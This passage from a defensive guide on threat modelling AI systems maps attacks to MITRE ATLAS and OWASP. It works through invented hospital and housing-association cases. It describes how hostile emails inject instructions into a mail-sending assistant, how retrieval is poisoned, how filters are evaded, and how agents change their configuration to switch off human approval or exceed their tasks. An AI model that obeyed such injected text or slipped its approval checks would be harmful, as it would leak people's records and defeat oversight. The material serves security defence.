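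Such a grant is more precise than Campbell's delegation token, but the authority that issues it still needs reliable information about where an instruction came from, which an agent misled by an email can't supply. An organisation can define the permitted steps in advance for routine work like checking invoices, but doing so is much harder for an assistant that accepts any request.

### Failures without an attacker

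Many failures have no attacker, although the design test assumes one. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example to cause a wrong answer or steal the model. Unintentional failures happen when the system produces an unsafe result without an adversary, for example because it can't handle tilted or noisy images or because its developers didn't test it in realistic conditions.

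A hospital's AI model could miss tumours because a new scanner tilts its images slightly or because of an evasion attack, and the access log would look the same in both cases. A faulty scanner should cause errors across most of the patients scanned on it, whereas an attacker is more likely to affect chosen images. This difference is only a clue, since an attacker could control the scanner. Staff can check whether tilting could cause the errors by tilting some correctly diagnosed images and running them through the model again.

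Zero-trust checks can also fail through accident or attack. An administrator's mistake and a deliberate change can produce the same bad rule, and a policy engine can go offline because of an attack or an error by the hosting provider. Better change control and spare capacity help in both cases. After an attack, the hospital also has to replace credentials and look for other changes, because the attacker may adapt to the repair and return.

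Some failures fit neither group neatly. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a victim but no outside adversary. A threat model should record both the cause and who suffers the harm, so that the safety team and the security team don't each leave such a case to the other.

Microsoft (2026) has since added seven categories to a separate taxonomy of failures in agentic systems, after 12 months of red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate attackers. The original version already included ways of bypassing human approval. Red-team exercises provide strong evidence of intentional failures but probably reveal fewer accidents, which teams have to look for in incident reports and everyday use.

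Accidents also need to be prioritized differently. Microsoft warns against multiplying impact by likelihood in very large systems, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends using impact to decide which risks come first and likelihood to decide how to respond. Staff can review a rare, severe failure by hand, while frequent failures need automatic controls. For the hospital, a gateway error that occasionally attaches one patient's result to another's record deserves attention before a common error that delays a reading by a few seconds.

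## Choosing the relevant threats from existing taxonomies

A hospital that knows how its checks can fail still has to decide which attacks to test them against first. Most teams start from a published threat taxonomy, which gives attacks names that suppliers and other security teams recognise and makes reviewers less likely to forget a whole type of attack. But the taxonomies classify different things, and none separates the attacks that zero-trust checks stop from those they let through.

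### What each taxonomy classifies

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks that corrupt what a model learns, mislead it in use or extract what it has learned. It does not cover attacks on the underlying platform, such as a break-in through an unpatched server, which belong to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. NIST's publication page lists corrections to the March 2025 edition but no replacement.

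MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two catalogues. ATT&CK describes how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and ATLAS uses the same format to describe attacks on AI systems. (ATLAS is unrelated to Atlas, the provenance system from Intel Labs.) In both, a "tactic" is an attacker's goal and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The catalogues now overlap. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, dated October 2026, adds techniques that target or use AI.

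OWASP, a volunteer community best known for its work on web security, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications consists of prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vector stores, misinformation, and unbounded consumption. In December 2025 it added a list for agentic applications, which covers hijacked goals, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain risks, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents.

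| Taxonomy | What one entry describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | An attack on a model or its training | Break-ins through ordinary software; failures without an attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS | One step an attacker takes, from early research to final damage | Accidents; how often attackers take each step |
| MITRE ATT&CK | One step in a conventional intrusion | Most attacks on what a model learns |
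| OWASP list for language-model applications | A risk in software built on a language model | Image classifiers and other predictive models |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | A risk in a system that acts through tools | Attacks on models that only classify or score |

The same event can therefore appear under several entries. An outside email that makes the manager's agent send out a contract has one entry in NIST's taxonomy, indirect prompt injection. ATLAS has at least three, for the injection, the use of the agent's tools and the removal of the data. OWASP's two lists cover it under prompt injection, excessive agency, hijacked goals and misuse of tools. A team that copied all of these into one register would have at least eight entries for one threat and could easily mistake them for separate threats.

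An entry number reliably identifies a threat only when the taxonomy's edition is also given. LLM10 meant model theft in OWASP's first list for language-model applications, but it means unbounded consumption in the 2025 list. ATLAS keeps its numbers but changes its names and adds entries often. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and credit one industry project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

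### The 16 tactics in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS data file of July 2026 defines 16 tactics.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the organisation's AI systems and research |
| Resource Development | Create, buy or steal accounts, infrastructure and models for later use |
| Initial Access | Get into the system |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model, through queries, a product that uses it, the physical source of its data, or full knowledge of its internals |
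| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in model files or other software |
| Persistence | Keep access after restarts and password changes, for instance through poisoned data |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Explore the system and the internal network |
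| Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the AI environment |
| Collection | Gather models, data and other useful information |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model, by training a stand-in, poisoning the target or crafting inputs |
| Command and Control | Communicate with systems already under the attacker's control |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen material out |
| Impact | Disrupt, corrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or undermine confidence in them |

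Fourteen of the tactics in MITRE ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are specific to AI. Reconnaissance and Resource Development mostly happen outside the organisation, where it has no enforcement point. Parts of AI Attack Staging also happen there, because an attacker can train a stand-in model on their own computer.

MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic on 27 October 2025. It covers an intruder who moves on to model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks or training pipelines. MITRE also warns that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Zero trust exists to limit such movement, so the existing checks should work best here. But an intruder can move by reusing a stolen access token, and a gateway that checks only that a token is valid will accept it.

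### What the maturity levels measure

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. The table counts the 77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques numbered T0000 to T0090 in the July 2026 file.

| Level | Evidence required | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting | 15 | 10% |
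| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | 71 | 50% |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident | 57 | 40% |

These figures exclude entries T0091 and above. An unofficial copy of the May edition, MITRE (2026), has 101 techniques, not counting sub-techniques, so the shares for the whole file may differ.

Even so, 40% of these entries have a record of real use, though many of them are ordinary steps. MITRE labels each entry by the kind of system it applies to, and 38 of the 143 are labeled only "Enterprise", which covers threats such as phishing and stolen passwords. Those entries belong in a threat model, but a team that already runs conventional security has probably considered them.

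The levels are easy to misread in three ways.

- **A technique can have a higher level than its sub-techniques.** Prompt injection as a whole is Realized, but the indirect kind is only Demonstrated. Manipulation of a model is Realized and so is malware hidden in a model file, while poisoned weights are only Demonstrated. A team should look up the narrowest entry that fits.
- **The level doesn't measure frequency.** One incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and a thousand more don't change the label.
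- **Some attacks rarely leave evidence.** Membership inference is Feasible, the lowest level, but it looks like ordinary use of the service, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

The labels can also look inconsistent. Deepfake-assisted phishing is labeled only Feasible, although its description cites many reported frauds, including one that cost an engineering company $25 million. MITRE may not have updated the label, or it may be applying its definition strictly, since those frauds deceived people rather than AI systems. A reviewer should read the description as well as the label.

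### How MITRE maps an incident

In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) summarises the method. The investigators matched the behaviour they saw to ATLAS tactics and techniques, drew the resulting attack flow, and used it to identify "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers rely on.

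Three invented incidents at the hospital show how this works. The entries come from ATLAS, but the incidents are not MITRE's findings.

| Stage | A poisoned tool | A malicious email | An exposed control panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool (T0010.005) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T0049) |
| Staying in | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) |
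| Finding keys | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) | None needed | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) |
| Getting data out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) |

The attackers get in by three different routes, but all three change the agent's configuration (T0081), for instance to switch off human approval. A single control at that step interrupts all three attacks if it stops the agent from writing to its own configuration and requires a person outside the agent's session to approve every change. It may not end the attacks, because the email could still persuade the agent to send a file straight away, without changing any settings.

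The chokepoints that investigators find depend on which incidents they collected. OpenClaw's incidents are a good guide to OpenClaw and to agents with similarly broad powers, but a weaker one to a hospital agent that can only read one inbox. This is a reason to be careful with the word "likeliest" in Sundar's title. A team can look for chokepoints in its own incident reports and test results, and even five or six cases may reveal a recurring step.

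### The preprint's table of threats

A table in *Zero Trust for AI Systems* is the most direct attempt to connect these taxonomies to zero trust. Each row names a threat, lists ATLAS and OWASP entries for it, and gives the enforcement point, the controls and the evidence an auditor should ask for. The table is useful because it links each threat to a control and then to a log or signature that an auditor can ask to see, but its choice of threats is less successful.

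The taxonomy's seven rows mix adversaries with attacks, so one event can fall under two rows with different remedies. If a labelling contractor marks tumours as healthy, the insider row lists network segmentation, least privilege and behaviour monitoring, while the data poisoning row lists provenance records, source authentication and hashes. Neither row includes a second doctor's review of the labels.

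The entries for the adversaries also fit badly:

- **Nation-states** have, besides supply-chain compromise, only T0000, Search Open Technical Databases, which means reading published papers and technical blogs. A student can do that. Campbell's controls for this row include hardware attestation and integrity monitoring, and neither has any effect on someone who reads a public paper.
- **External attackers** have T0040, access to a model's query interface. ATLAS describes this as legitimate access, which Campbell's external attackers lack by definition.
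- **Insiders** have T0007 and T0035, which cover finding and collecting AI artifacts. Those entries describe theft, and any intruder might do the same after getting in. They leave out sabotage, such as false labels.

Campbell's mappings use only eight ATLAS techniques and four of OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, though he calls them "intentionally comprehensive". The table omits membership inference, agents that send data out through their tools, and model extraction through queries, although he mentions the last in his description of external attackers. It also cites nothing from OWASP's agentic list, which was about two months old when he submitted the preprint. That omission is surprising because his design includes a delegation token for agents, and the list includes abuse of identity and privilege.

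The simplest fix is to split the table in two. The first part would list adversaries and the access each starts with, as the grid of five actors does. The second would list attacks, their taxonomy entries and the access each requires. Matching the two parts on access shows which adversaries can carry out which attacks, so the nation-state no longer needs a technique listed only for it.

### Four questions

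A team can use the two lists to choose its threats by asking four questions about each entry.

1. **Can this adversary reach the surface?** If nobody on the list of adversaries can, the team sets the entry aside and records what would bring it back, such as a new customer interface. ATLAS's system labels speed this up. Of the 143 entries counted above, 44 apply only to generative or agentic systems, so a hospital with nothing but an X-ray classifier could drop them at once.
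2. **Does an authorised request suffice?** The answer is yes if the attacker only has to use permissions that someone granted, or to supply something that an authorised job will fetch. It is no if they must first steal a credential, break in or tamper with equipment.
3. **What evidence of real use exists?** The ATLAS level is a starting point. The team should then ask whether the known cases resemble its own system.
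4. **How far does the damage spread?** Three answers are enough: broad, for many patients, staff or systems; middle, for one service or agent; and narrow, for one image or record.

The team then sorts the entries in steps, without multiplying scores. It drops entries that fail question 1. Those with a "yes" to question 2 come first, because the hospital's existing checks will let them through. Within each group, entries with a broader spread rank higher, and the ATLAS level breaks ties. If two entries are still tied, the one more likely to harm patients goes first.

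Question 4 comes before question 3 because the levels are coarse and sometimes out of date, while a team can usually use its own map to trace how damage would spread.

### Twelve entries in order

The ranking below assumes the hospital sells its X-ray service to other clinics, pays an outside contractor for labels, downloads some of its models, and gives its staff email agents that can send messages and attach files.

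| Rank | ATLAS entry and level | Who can reach it | Does an authorised request suffice? | Spread, and reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training Data Poisoning (T0020), Realized | Labelling contractor | Yes | Broad. The model may miss similar tumours in every later patient until someone retrains it |
| 2 | AI Software (T0010.001), Realized | Package maintainer | Yes, the training job installs the package | Broad. The code can reach the job's images, keys and models |
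| 3 | Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000), Realized | Publisher of a model the hospital downloads | Yes, an authorised job loads the file | Broad, but much smaller if staff first load the file in isolation |
| 4 | AI Agent Tool (T0010.005), Realized | Developer of a tool the agents use | Yes | Broad. It affects every mailbox connected to the tool, but not diagnoses |
| 5 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001), Demonstrated | Anyone who can email staff | Yes, within the agent's permissions | Broad. One email can go to every employee, but the evidence level is lower |
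| 6 | Extract AI Model (T0024.002), Realized | Paying clinic | Yes | Middle. The hospital loses the value of one model |
| 7 | Denial of AI Service (T0029), Demonstrated | Paying clinic | Yes, up to its limits | Middle. Readings on shared machines slow down |
| 8 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000), Demonstrated | Anyone who can email staff | Yes | Middle. It affects one agent, but lasts into later sessions |
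| 9 | Evade AI Model (T0015), Realized | Paying clinic, or whoever controls a scanner | Yes | Narrow. Each attack changes one reading |
| 10 | Infer Training Data Membership (T0024.000), Feasible | Paying clinic | Yes | Narrow. Each attack exposes one patient |
| 11 | Valid Accounts (T0012), Realized | Outsider with a stolen password | No, the attacker must steal it first | Broad, depending on the account. Zero trust already targets this attack |
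| 12 | Hardware (T0010.000), Feasible | State service | No, it requires tampering with equipment | Broad, but costly to carry out and without a known incident |

Search Open Technical Databases, the preprint's entry for nation-states, is not on the list. Anyone can search these databases, but doing so causes no damage by itself. The hospital can address this threat by deciding what its staff publish about their systems.

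The team uses the ranking to decide which entries to examine first. If an entry ranks low because of a control, its rank does not justify switching that control off.

### Where reviewers would disagree

Many reviewers would put indirect prompt injection first. The four entries above it all require the hospital to choose a particular contractor, package, model or tool, whereas anyone who has a staff member's email address can attempt an injection. The procedure covers whether an adversary can reach the surface, but not how many can. Raising the "Demonstrated" label on injection would only tie it with the poisoned tool. Ranking injection first makes sense if the agents can send files to outsiders without approval. If they can only draft messages for a person to send, fifth is probably high enough.

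Stolen passwords would be near the top of most conventional lists because they are a common way into an organisation. They rank eleventh here on the assumption that the hospital's device and behaviour checks work. If a test shows that a stolen session survives revocation, or that one shared credential opens several systems, that assumption is wrong. The answer to question 2 then becomes "yes" for practical purposes, and stolen passwords move into the top five.

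A privacy officer could reasonably object to ranking membership inference tenth. Its damage is narrow but irreversible, and the "Feasible" label may only mean that victims don't notice the attack. If a patient's presence in the training data would by itself reveal a diagnosis, membership inference should rank above model theft, which costs the hospital money but doesn't harm patients.

Model extraction ranks sixth and denial of service seventh, but their order depends on whose loss counts more. A commercial director would keep this order, while an emergency doctor would reverse it unless the hospital has set aside machines for urgent cases.

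The "Realized" label on evasion is weak evidence that the hospital faces this threat. ATLAS describes the technique mainly through malware detectors and biometric checks, where an attacker gains directly from a wrong answer, but few people gain from a wrong X-ray reading. An insurer that used the same model to approve claims would have good reason to rank evasion much higher.

The list has no row for an agent that exceeds its task without an attacker, because ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. The closest entry on OWASP's agentic list is "Rogue agents". The hospital should add a row for this threat and, by the same rules, place it in the top five, because it requires only an authorised request, could cause broad damage, and is supported by evidence from a real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

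Because ATLAS now changes monthly, the team should record the edition beside each entry and compare the new file with the old one, which takes far less time than starting again. The team should ask all four questions about each new entry, but when only an entry's level has changed, it needs to recheck only the ties it used that level to break.

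## A worked threat model for a document assistant

The hospital's example ranked threats, but a finished threat model also includes, for each attack, the check it meets, a control and a record showing that the control works. This section uses the example of Millbrook Homes, a housing association with 6,000 flats. Its staff ask an assistant about tenancies, repairs and contracts, and the assistant can send mail for them. Millbrook and all its figures are invented.

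### Starting from a published procedure

Many threat-modelling procedures derive from STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst diagrams the system's processes, data stores and data flows, then asks which of the six could affect each.

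*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts this to machine learning in four steps. First, a team maps the data flows from ingestion to inference and tags the "probabilistic trust boundaries" along them. Second, it lists the threats at each boundary. Third, it draws attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. Finally, it chooses mitigations by risk score.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries. It treats flows inside a boundary as secure because the components there trust one another, an assumption zero trust rejects. If Millbrook's team put the document index and the model inside one boundary, it would skip the flow between them, which the most serious attack on the assistant uses. The team therefore examines every flow, including those inside a boundary.

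Microsoft also advises teams to write down what a system should never do. Millbrook has two such rules: the assistant must never send a tenant's record to an address that isn't on that tenant's file, and it must never change anyone's bank details.

### Assets, enforcement points and assumptions

A question passes through the system like this:

1. Each night, Millbrook copies incoming mail from tenants, contractors and councils into the document index, next to its own files.
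2. A staff member asks a question, and the inference gateway checks her identity and device.
3. The retrieval service finds the ten documents closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer on Millbrook's own servers. It is an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, and Millbrook fine-tuned it on 20,000 old staff replies.
5. If the model calls the mail tool, the tool gateway checks that the staff member may send mail, then sends it.

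The most valuable assets are the tenants' records, which include rent arrears and medical needs. The other assets are the contracts, the mail sent in Millbrook's name, the index, the model artifact and its training data, the assistant's standing instructions, and the staff's trust in the assistant's answers.

Millbrook has six enforcement points: at the index intake, in front of the fine-tuning data, and at the model registry, the inference gateway, the tool gateway and the screen that displays answers.

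The model rests on five assumptions, which a reviewer can test:

- Nobody has compromised the policy engine or the signing keys.
- The assistant keeps no memory between sessions and has no tool except mail.
- The display removes outside images and links from answers.
- The index labels each document correctly as inside or outside text.
- Anyone in the world can send Millbrook an email.

### The table

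| Adversary | Surface | Access needed | Check passed or failed | Failure mode | Taxonomy entry | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Document index | Any mail account | Passes: the mail has no malware, and the staff member may send mail | The assistant mails a tenant's record to the attacker | ATLAS T0051.001, T0086 | No sending from a session that has read outside text | Tool-gateway log that shows the session's label |
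| Dishonest contractor | Document index | A mail account Millbrook knows | Passes: the sender is genuine | Staff receive false prices or payment terms | OWASP LLM09 | Show the source beside each answer, and check payments in the finance system | Monthly sample of answers with their sources |
| Package maintainer | Fine-tuning job | Release rights over a library | Passes: an authorised job installs it | Hostile code reads the training data and keys | ATLAS T0010.001 | Pinned hashes, and no internet access for the job | Build record and log of blocked connections |
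| Publisher of the base model | Model registry | An account on a model-sharing site | Passes: Millbrook signs what it downloads | The file runs code or contains a backdoor | ATLAS T0011.000, T0018 | Load it in isolation and evaluate it before signing | Both results, tied to the hash of the released file |
| Employee with a grievance | Fine-tuning data | The right to write replies | Passes: the replies are authentic | The model favours one contractor | ATLAS T0020 | A cap on examples from one author, and a second reader | Author recorded for each example |
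| Thief with a stolen login | Inference gateway | A password or a live session | A password alone fails the device check; a stolen session may pass | The thief reads records in bulk | ATLAS T0012 | Credentials tied to the device, and short sessions | Time from revocation to the last accepted request |
| Curious employee | Retrieval service | An ordinary login | Passes, if the service can read more than the employee can | The answer reveals a file the employee can't open | OWASP LLM02 | Retrieve only what the person asking may read | Refusals logged for a test account |
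| None | Mail tool | The sending rights it already has | Passes: the call is authorised | The right letter goes to the wrong tenant | OWASP LLM06 | Match the recipient to the tenancy file | Log of mismatches |

Seven of the eight failures get past the existing checks. The outside sender comes first under the selection questions used for the hospital, because the assistant can send mail without approval and one email could expose many tenants.

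### One path in figures

The first row becomes a calculation if the team estimates four numbers. D is the number of hostile documents that arrive in a year, R the share that the assistant retrieves, O the share of those that it obeys, and F the share that a filter catches. Then:

harmful actions a year = D × R × O × (1 − F)

Suppose 200 hostile documents arrive each year, and the assistant retrieves 10% of them and follows the instructions in 5% of those it retrieves. Without a filter, that gives 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 harmful action a year. A filter that catches 90% reduces this to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

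The filter also creates work for staff. If Millbrook receives 250,000 outside emails a year and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to release 2,500 emails by hand.

The alternative is to remove the sending tool from any session that has read outside text. When the retrieval service returns an outside document, it marks the session, and the policy engine refuses every call to the mail tool until the session ends. Like the information-flow rule described earlier, this works even if the model follows the instructions in the hostile email. If outside documents are labeled correctly, the expected number of harmful actions along this path is zero.

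This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, because answering outside mail is much of its job. It can still draft a reply, but a person has to send it, so automatic replies at night stop. If staff send 4,000 of these replies a year and each takes two minutes, Millbrook loses about 133 hours of staff time.

Careless design could cause far more sessions to lose the tool. Suppose 30% of the index is outside mail and each question retrieves ten documents at random. The chance that all ten are internal is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of sessions would lose the tool, including those that didn't need outside mail. Millbrook should keep outside mail in a separate index and search it only when the staff member asks for it.

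### The same path with an attacker who adapts

Suppose the attacker learns what the assistant tends to obey and what the filter misses. The assistant now obeys half of the hostile documents it retrieves, and the filter catches only half. The result is 200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5 harmful actions a year, 50 times the earlier figure with a filter. The assistant's higher rate of obedience accounts for a factor of ten, and the rise in the filter's miss rate from 10% to 50% accounts for a factor of five.

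| Case | Filter only | Sending tool removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker | 0.1 a year | 0 on this path |
| Adapting attacker | 5 a year | 0 on this path |

Based on the second row, the filter is the worse choice unless an incident is trivial. A manager who saw only the first row might reasonably choose the filter, since 133 hours of staff time is a lot to spend to prevent one incident a decade.

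The average rate is also misleading when only a few attackers adapt. Suppose 196 of the 200 documents are crude and four come from an attacker who adapts. With the filter in place, the crude ones cause 196 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.098 harmful actions a year, and the other four cause 4 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.1. So 2% of the documents cause about half of the harmful actions but barely change the average the team would measure from its logs.

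Removing the tool has a weak point too, because it relies on documents being labelled correctly. If staff forward outside mail to one another and the index then treats 1% of hostile documents as internal, the adapting attacker gets 200 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.1 harmful actions a year when there is no filter. An attacker could raise that figure by asking staff to forward a message. The filter is therefore worth keeping as a second layer.

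### Measurements that could replace the invented rates

The closest match to Millbrook is a contest that Microsoft and others ran on a simulated email assistant with a mail-sending tool. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports about 371,000 attempts in the contest's first phase. The assistant retrieved the hostile email in 362,000 of them. In about 24,400 of those (6.7%), it called the mail tool with the address and content the attack required. The defences detected about 21,400 of these successful attacks, or 88%.

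Both percentages are close to Millbrook's ordinary case, though the totals pool different models and defences. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish, but these figures alone would overstate the system's safety, because contestants could keep trying. On the hardest retrieval task, where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that faced a text classifier on GPT-4o-mini eventually beat it.

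The second phase used improved defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from each phase against the same classifiers. The two versions caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase attacks but only 42% and 49% of the second-phase ones. The invented figure of one half is therefore realistic for a filter of this type.

Some filters remained more effective. A language model that judged each email caught 99.4% of the first set and 96.5% of the second. Teams that beat it in the first phase needed 506 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the text classifier, although the numbers varied enormously between teams. With a filter that catches 96.5% of attacks, Millbrook's adapting attacker would cause 0.35 harmful actions a year instead of 5. Contestants learned after each attempt which stage had failed, but a stranger writing to Millbrook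 would not.

| Input | Invented values | Nearest measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents | 200 a year | About 8 in every million web pages |
| Retrieved | 10% | None without preparation; 80% to nearly 100% with it |
| Obeyed | 5%, then 50% | Up to 8% for injections found on the web; 32% to 90% for open-weight models in harder tests |
| Caught by the filter | 90%, then 50% | 42% to 68% for text classifiers; 96.5% to 99.4% for a model acting as judge |

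The web figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), who searched 1.2 billion addresses for about 4,000 telltale phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. At that rate, Millbrook's 250,000 emails would include about two hostile ones. The true number could be much higher, because the search missed unfamiliar wording and an attacker may target Millbrook specifically. However, many of the injections were harmless attempts to confuse bots, such as an order to return random numbers.

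Khodayari and colleagues then tested 13 models on the injections. Models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Millbrook could easily do the same by passing emails to the model with their headers and formatting intact. It shouldn't rely on the lower rates, though, because the injections were existing texts that nobody had adapted to the models.

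Open-weight models do worse against stronger attacks. Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injection, obeyed fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks but 32% of those replayed from the email contest. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions hidden in technical documents succeeded on average 84% to 90% of the time against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. By choosing a small model that it can run itself, Millbrook may therefore lose more security than any filter restores.

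The invented retrieval rate is the least realistic of the four. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile text in each of 11 document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. Before any changes, the text never appeared among the five results the system retrieved. They then added a short string of words, often only five to ten tokens, to make the text resemble a particular question. The system retrieved the altered text almost every time on most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time on the harder ones. Preparing the string cost as little as $0.21 per question.

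An attacker has to guess what staff will ask, but "What is the repairs budget?" is an easy guess at a housing association. The attacker also needs a good idea of which embedding model the system uses to turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a string built for a small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. If an attacker overcomes both obstacles and reaches a 90% retrieval rate, ten emails would cause 10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.25 harmful actions, more than 200 crude emails cause with no filter at all.

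### Measuring the inputs at Millbrook

Published rates show which values are plausible, but Millbrook's may differ because it has its own model, mail and questions. Millbrook can measure three of the inputs fairly well.

The number of hostile documents is the hardest figure to estimate. If staff inspect 3,000 random emails and find nothing, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 250 emails a year. They therefore can't use a clean sample of that size to tell an organisation with no attackers from one with 200 hostile documents. They also have to read the raw source of each email, because text that isn't visible on screen still reaches the model. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

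To test retrieval, the team can plant harmless marked documents in a staging copy of the index and replay a month of real questions. One set of these documents should be written normally and another tuned to likely questions. The team should count sessions rather than documents because one poisoned document can affect many users, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out. If 30 sessions retrieve the same email and the assistant follows its instructions 5% of the time, that email causes 1.5 harmful actions on average.

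To measure obedience, the team points the mail tool at a test address and feeds the assistant hostile documents. The number of trials needed for a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × O × (1 − O) ÷ e²

With O near 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,800. Smaller tests are much less precise. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used 24 trials for each combination of attack and defence, and the true rate behind one of its results could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The trials should also use many different texts, because repeating one email 1,800 times would mostly measure how the assistant handles that email.

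The choice of texts matters as much as their number. In the public competition described earlier, attacks succeeded in no more than 8.5% of attempts against any model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate against the most susceptible model was 53%. They warn that even their competition rates aren't real-world frequencies. Millbrook should record the average success rate for ordinary attacks and the rate for selected ones, and base its controls on the second.

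The filter needs testing on the documents the assistant obeyed. In the email contest, the defences flagged about half of all retrieved emails, but 88% of those that produced the full harmful action, because the more forceful texts were easier to detect. Using the figure for all retrieved emails in the formula would have made the filter look much worse than it was.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also gives a reason to spend less effort on estimating these obedience rates. A warning in the prompt only reduced an attacker's estimated success over ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. With two monitors outside the model, the estimates were 30.7% and 7.7%, and they stayed the same when measured obedience rates replaced assumed ones. The exact values won't carry over, because the model tested was very small and part of the study is simulation, but an error in the estimated obedience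 rate does no harm if a control works the same way however often the model obeys.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for the map, the assumptions, the completed table, the "never do" rules and a week of gateway logs. Each control should have a named owner and an open or closed ticket. The reviewer should also ask who can revoke a customer's or partner's access, and how quickly. This question comes from the 2019 checklist by Marshall and colleagues, which also suggests collecting news reports of attacks on similar products, a quick way to find rows missing from the table.

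*Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists the minimum evidence that each layer should produce:

- **Data:** an inventory of datasets with their sources, a hash taken at ingestion, and a list of who has access.
- **Model supply chain:** a hash of the model, a signature from the build process, and a basic list of dependencies.
- **Pipeline:** build logs with timestamps, a description of the build environment, and a record of who approved deployment.
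- **Inference:** authentication logs, basic information about inputs and outputs, and each policy decision with its reason.

Campbell's template also requires organisations to keep policy logs for at least 90 days, but none of the required log fields records which documents the model had read. Millbrook could produce the whole package and still be unable to show that its main control works. The reviewer should ask for one more field, recording whether the model had read outside text during the session when the gateway made its decision.

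### Omissions that show a model is incomplete

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three published methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list for language-model applications. Nine of its ten categories applied to this system, and all three methods missed the same five: supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. One method also missed prompt injection. The study covered only one case, and the researchers had to judge how to match threats to categories, but the system is similar enough to Millbrook's that a reviewer should check those five categories first.

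Millbrook's table has rows for suppliers, excessive agency and misinformation. It covers output handling only through the assumption that the display removes links and images, and that assumption needs testing. It does not cover leaks of the standing instructions. The team can omit this risk if it confirms in writing that the instructions contain no secrets.

Other gaps are visible without a taxonomy:

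- The index appears as a data store but not as an input to the model.
- A filter is the only control in a row where the harm would be serious.
- A row has a control but no evidence, or its evidence is a policy document instead of a log.
- The team closed a threat as "unlikely" without a plan for what to do if it happens.
- Every row has an attacker.

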